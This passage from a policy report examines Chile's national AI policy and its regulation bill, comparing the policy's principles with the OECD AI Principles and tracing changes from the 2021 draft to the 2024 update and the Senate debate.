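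Boric's government then went beyond guides. In May 2024, when it presented the updated policy, it also sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, Boletín 16821-19. The bill follows the European model and sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

- *Unacceptable risk*: banned uses, such as subliminal manipulation and scoring people by their social behaviour.
- *High risk*: systems that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. They would need risk management, sound data, records and human oversight.
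- *Limited risk*: systems whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine.
- *No evident risk*: everything else, with no special duties.

Companies would classify their own systems, without prior approval from the state. Boric's bill gave enforcement to the new data protection agency, so the delay in setting up that agency could hold back the AI rules too.

The Chamber of Deputies passed the bill in 2025 and sent it to the Senate. In August 2026, T13 reported in *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* that José Antonio Kast's government, which followed Boric's, would file an amendment replacing the entire text. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's version "incongruent" and objected that it was based on European rules focused on prevention and prohibition. She wanted to follow the United States and Singapore instead, with more emphasis on investment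 and innovation.

This reopened the argument over the 2021 policy's light approach. *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (Corvalán, 2026) reported experts' warnings that it would be hard to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. The opinion column *Ley de IA en Chile* (Gandolfi, 2026) argued that the debate should be about which form of governance would protect people while Chile develops its own capabilities, rather than whether to accelerate or restrict AI.

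Lincolao's draft also drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the president's advisers, the Ministry of Finance and the ministry that handles the president's legislation, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology firms write off the full cost of investments at once.

The bill was still going through the Senate in November 2026. According to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, the Senate's stated aim is a rule proportionate to the context and actual impact of each technology. Supporters of either version could accept that wording, so it does not show how much of Boric's four-tier system will remain.

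## What are its principles, and how closely do they follow the OECD's?

The policy's four cross-cutting principles cover many of the same topics as the OECD AI Principles, which Chile had already accepted. They follow the OECD closely on human rights, fairness and sustainable development. They are weaker on safety and transparency, and none covers accountability, meaning who must answer for what an AI system does.

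### What the four principles ask for

The well-being principle also covers human rights and security. In the decree, the Ministry of Science promises to use AI to improve people's quality of life, address its risks and respect human rights without restriction. Algorithms and training data must be secure, especially when the data are personal. The ministry also promises to assess risks and vulnerabilities. It wants to avoid datasets that lead to arbitrary discrimination and to protect critical algorithms whose breach could endanger national security.

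The principle on sustainable development is mainly economic. The ministry expects AI to help emerging countries diversify their economies and make their industries more productive. It adds that this should take social and environmental considerations into account, but doesn't explain what they are.

Inclusive AI is by far the longest of the four principles. AI must not discriminate based on protected categories or harm any group. The ministry mentions gender and sexual diversity, indigenous peoples, people with disabilities, the economically vulnerable and children. It also uses this principle to cover transparency, data quality, cooperation between disciplines, open public deliberation and separate strategies for Chile's regions, several of which have little to do with inclusion.

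Under "globalised and evolving AI", the ministry promises to align its actions with the agreements Chile has joined, such as the OECD AI Principles, and to update those actions as Chile joins others. This is in tension with its other promise, a "camino propio" (a path of Chile's own), which need not be the one northern countries follow.

### How the draft's six principles became four

The ministry's draft had six principles, and respondents to the public consultation said how far they agreed with each. The table shows the results from the ministry's consultation report and compares the draft with the decree.

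| Draft principle | Strongly agreed | Where it went in the decree |
|---|---|---|
| People-centred AI | 59.9% | Well-being, human rights and security |
| AI for sustainable economic development | 63.6% | Sustainable development |
| Safe AI | 65.2% | Split between well-being and inclusive AI |
| Inclusive AI | 54.5% | Inclusive AI |
| AI in society | 51.3% | Inclusive AI |
| Globalised AI | 44.4% | Globalised and evolving AI |

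Safe AI drew the largest share of "strongly agree" answers but did not remain a separate principle. It led sustainable development by only about three respondents. When "agree" answers are included, sustainable development comes first, at about 91%, and safe AI second, at 89.4%. Still, these results gave the ministry no reason to break up the principle.

In its consultation report, the ministry says that it moved the content of safe AI into inclusive AI. That is only partly right. The draft principle had four elements:

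- *Transparency and explainability* did move to inclusive AI. The ministry kept the opening sentence almost word for word and replaced "safe" with "inclusive".
- *Data integrity and quality* went to inclusive AI too, but the security of data went to the well-being principle.
- *Risk assessment* went to the well-being principle. The ministry made it slightly firmer, since the draft said only that assessments "should" take place, and only for personal data. But it dropped an explicit reference to "poisoned" data, which attackers have altered to corrupt what a system learns.
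- *Cybersecurity measures to make automated systems work correctly* mostly disappeared. The decree keeps the general demand for secure systems and adds the protection of critical algorithms.

The ministry contradicts its own account elsewhere in the consultation report. In its note on people-centred AI, it says it added secure systems, risk assessments and critical algorithms to that principle, which matches the decree. The report is also misleading on sustainable development. The ministry says it made this part of the policy's objective, which does mention it, but it also remains a separate principle.

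The most important loss was the reference to systems working correctly. A hospital's diagnostic system can be well protected from hackers and still give wrong results. The ministry also removed a sentence saying AI should avoid harming people directly or indirectly, and a promise to promote AI that does not damage the environment. It added respect for human rights, which treaties and courts support. That is a gain, but it doesn't fully replace the broader duty to avoid harm, because a faulty system can hurt someone without clearly violating a human right.

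### What Chile had accepted at the OECD

The OECD AI Principles come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first AI standard agreed between governments. Forty-two countries signed up that month, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019).

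The OECD lists Chile, a member state, as an adherent to its AI Principles. In its December 2020 draft, the ministry wrote that Chile had joined "this year", probably in a sentence left over from 2019. The decree gives no date for Chile's adherence. In the 2024 update, the ministry credits the recommendations to an "influential" OECD AI Council, but the OECD has no such body.

An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but governments are expected to do their utmost to implement it, and members that don't intend to do so usually abstain. Chile had therefore made a political commitment about two years before Piñera signed the policy.

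The OECD document has two parts. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and individuals that play an active role in an AI system's life cycle, including those that deploy or operate it. The second contains five recommendations to governments. The ministry also took its definition of AI from this document. That makes Chile's policy easier to compare with rules elsewhere, because the European Union, the United States and the United Nations, among others, now use the OECD's definition in their rules or guidance.

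The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles in May 2024, so it is fairer to compare the 2021 policy with the original wording.

### Where the two sets match

| OECD principle | Closest principle in the policy | Closest objectives | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Well-being; sustainable development; inclusive AI | 2.7 (climate); 3.6.1 and 3.6.2 (women in AI) | Close |
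| Human-centred values and fairness | Well-being; inclusive AI | 3.1.1 (rules that respect fundamental rights); 3.6.3 (gender equity in AI systems) | Close on rights, silent on human control |
| Transparency and explainability | Part of inclusive AI | 3.1.2 (algorithmic transparency); 3.3.1 (consumers) | Partial |
| Robustness, security and safety | Part of well-being | 3.5.1 (cybersecurity) | Partial |
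| Accountability | None | Fragments of 1.3.1 (data) and 3.3.1 (consumers) | Weak |

The recommendations to governments fit the policy's axes much better.

| OECD recommendation | Axis | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI research and development | 2 | 2.2 to 2.4 |
| Foster a digital ecosystem for AI | 1 | 1.2.1 to 1.2.4 (infrastructure); 1.3.1 (data) |
| Shape an enabling policy environment | 3 | 3.1.1 (regulation) |
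| Build skills and prepare for changes in work | 1 and 3 | 1.1.1 to 1.1.6 (talent); 3.2.1 and 3.2.2 (work) |
| Cooperate internationally | 2 and 3 | 2.1 (indicators); 3.1.1 (international standards); 3.4.1 (intellectual property) |

The policy also matches the OECD's recommendations in some details. The ministry promises to explore regulatory sandboxes, in line with the OECD's suggestion of controlled environments for testing AI. It also promises indicators, and the OECD asks governments to develop comparable measures of AI research and use. So the policy follows the OECD more closely on skills, research and investment than on standards of conduct.

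This may be partly because a ministry can turn a recommendation to governments directly into a list of tasks. To follow the OECD principles, the ministry has to say how companies and public bodies should behave, which is harder in a document with little force over companies.

### Three weak matches

The first problem is transparency, which the policy's principle treats mainly as a way to reveal bias in data. The OECD, by contrast, wants people to know when they are dealing with an AI system, including at work. It also wants those affected to understand the outcome, and those harmed by it to be able to challenge it.

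Considering only whether an AI system treats groups equally is too narrow. If a bank's system refuses someone a loan because it recorded the wrong income, the applicant needs an explanation and a way to correct the mistake, even if the system treats every group equally. The policy's objectives on algorithmic transparency and consumers partly address these needs, but neither of its objectives on work includes a commitment to tell employees when an AI system is assessing them.

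The policy seems to match the OECD's robustness principle more closely than it does, because the Spanish word *seguridad* can mean both safety and security. The ministry's text on the well-being principle is mostly about security and biased data. The OECD also asks that systems function properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions. It asks developers and operators to keep records that let others trace how a system reached its results. The draft's line on correct functioning was closer to the OECD's standard, so cutting it moved the policy further away.

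The decree comes closest to the OECD's continuous risk management in its part on gender, where the ministry promises requirements for evaluating AI systems throughout their life cycle, with stricter criteria for critical uses. These requirements are meant to prevent gender discrimination, but the same method would work for other kinds of failure.

Accountability is the clearest gap. The ministry includes it when listing the OECD's principles in the decree, and translates the term, which the draft had left in English, but none of the policy's own four principles is an equivalent. The policy's objective refers to cross-cutting principles of "opportunity and responsibility", but none of the four has either name.

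The two texts assign duties differently. The OECD says that AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of their systems, according to their role and the context. The policy's principles are mostly about what "AI" or the government's "actions" should do, so they rarely identify a company, agency or official who has to answer for a failure. In the introduction, the ministry writes that all of us become responsible for reducing AI's risks, but a duty shared this widely is very hard to enforce.

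Some of the objectives do help. The ministry wants clear responsibilities for data within the state, and it mentions liability rules for AI services sold to consumers. These measures would cover only some uses of AI, so a public body that wrongly refused someone a benefit could still blame its supplier, and the supplier could blame the data.

### A path of Chile's own

The ministry bases its reservation about northern models on who wrote the existing rules. It cites a 2020 survey by Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, in which two of 36 sets of AI principles came from Latin America. It also cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents with ethical guidelines, none of which came from Latin America or Africa. The ministry argues that ethical questions about AI have no single answer because societies differ in culture and needs.

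The OECD's drafting process gives this complaint some support. Its expert group met only in the northern hemisphere, twice in Paris and once each in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Dubai. But Chile was a member of the OECD when it adopted the principles, and by 2020 seven Latin American countries had signed up to them, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina. The complaint therefore applies less to the OECD than to guidelines that governments, companies and universities in the north wrote on their own.

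At least on paper, a distinctly Chilean AI policy conflicts little with the OECD principles. Four of the five allow people to adapt their actions to the context. Chile can write rules for its own institutions and pay special attention to indigenous peoples or remote regions without departing from any of the principles. A conflict would arise only if Chile rejected one of them, and the ministry doesn't identify any as unsuitable.

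The reservation also does not explain why the policy says less than the OECD about accountability and reliable systems. Chileans need both as much as people in the north do, and the ministry gives no local reason for the difference. The policy's most local features are additions to the OECD's text, and the ministry measures much of its progress against OECD averages.

The phrase is also broad enough to support almost any later decision. A government could cite Chile's needs to justify adopting stricter rules than other countries have or rejecting European ones.

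### Labbé and freedom of thought

A different criticism, made by the legal scholar María Francisca Labbé (2022) of the Universidad del Desarrollo in *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial: desafíos para la libertad*, is that the policy overlooks what AI could do to human thought. She starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes people as endowed with reason and conscience, and argues that human dignity lies in those two attributes. If machines come to think for people, she argues, human freedom shrinks to almost nothing, even if the machines are useful.

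Labbé supports wider use of AI and calls the policy an advance, "but not everything". She wants the state to guarantee free and equal access to a good internet connection, protect digital identity, and recognise education for digital life as a right. Above all, she wants it to recognise that both the state and AI serve the human person. She recommends putting these rights in the constitution.

The policy promises to respect human rights without restriction, which logically includes freedom of thought and conscience. But when the ministry lists the rights that AI puts at risk, it includes dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and non-discrimination, and omits freedom of thought. The policy also promises to teach critical thinking in schools and widen access to the internet, but as policy aims rather than rights that a person could claim.

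The ministry comes close to Labbé's concern when it writes that AI is changing the nature of human beings and society. It concludes that people from many disciplines and the public should discuss AI, but Labbé would want firmer limits.

She doesn't explain how relying on a machine for some decisions leads people to lose the ability to think freely, and people have long relied on doctors, books and calculators without losing it. A more specific worry would be that companies design systems to steer people's choices without their knowledge. The disclosures the ministry wants from sellers would address part of that problem, but the ministry proposes nothing similar for political persuasion.

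The constitution already contained some of what Labbé asked for. It says the state serves the human person, and an October 2021 amendment added that scientific and technological development must serve people. The same amendment protects brain activity and the information that comes from it. The amendment doesn't mention AI, but it gives her argument a stronger legal basis than the policy does.

### The updated policy's three principles

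The 2024 update has three principles:

- Ethical and responsible use of AI, centred on people.
- AI in the service of sustainable development.
- AI developed through international cooperation and the involvement of many groups.

Inclusion is no longer a principle in its own right. The ministry made inclusion and non-discrimination a separate part of axis 3, which it renamed "governance and ethics", and gave children their own part. These topics now have objectives, which may advance them more than a general principle did.

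The update adopts the OECD's newer definition of AI, which adds content to the list of outputs so that it clearly includes systems that generate text or images. The newer definition also allows for objectives that nobody has stated explicitly.

The ministry could hardly have followed the OECD's revised principles as well, because the decree approving the policy update is dated 11 April 2024 and the OECD made its revisions on 3 May. The OECD now asks for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. It also moved traceability and risk management into the accountability principle, which made that principle considerably more demanding.

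The ministry had already made two other changes similar to the OECD's. Its update added objectives on combating disinformation and on using renewable energy to develop AI, while the OECD added passages on disinformation and environmental sustainability. Accountability still does not appear in the title of any of Chile's principles.
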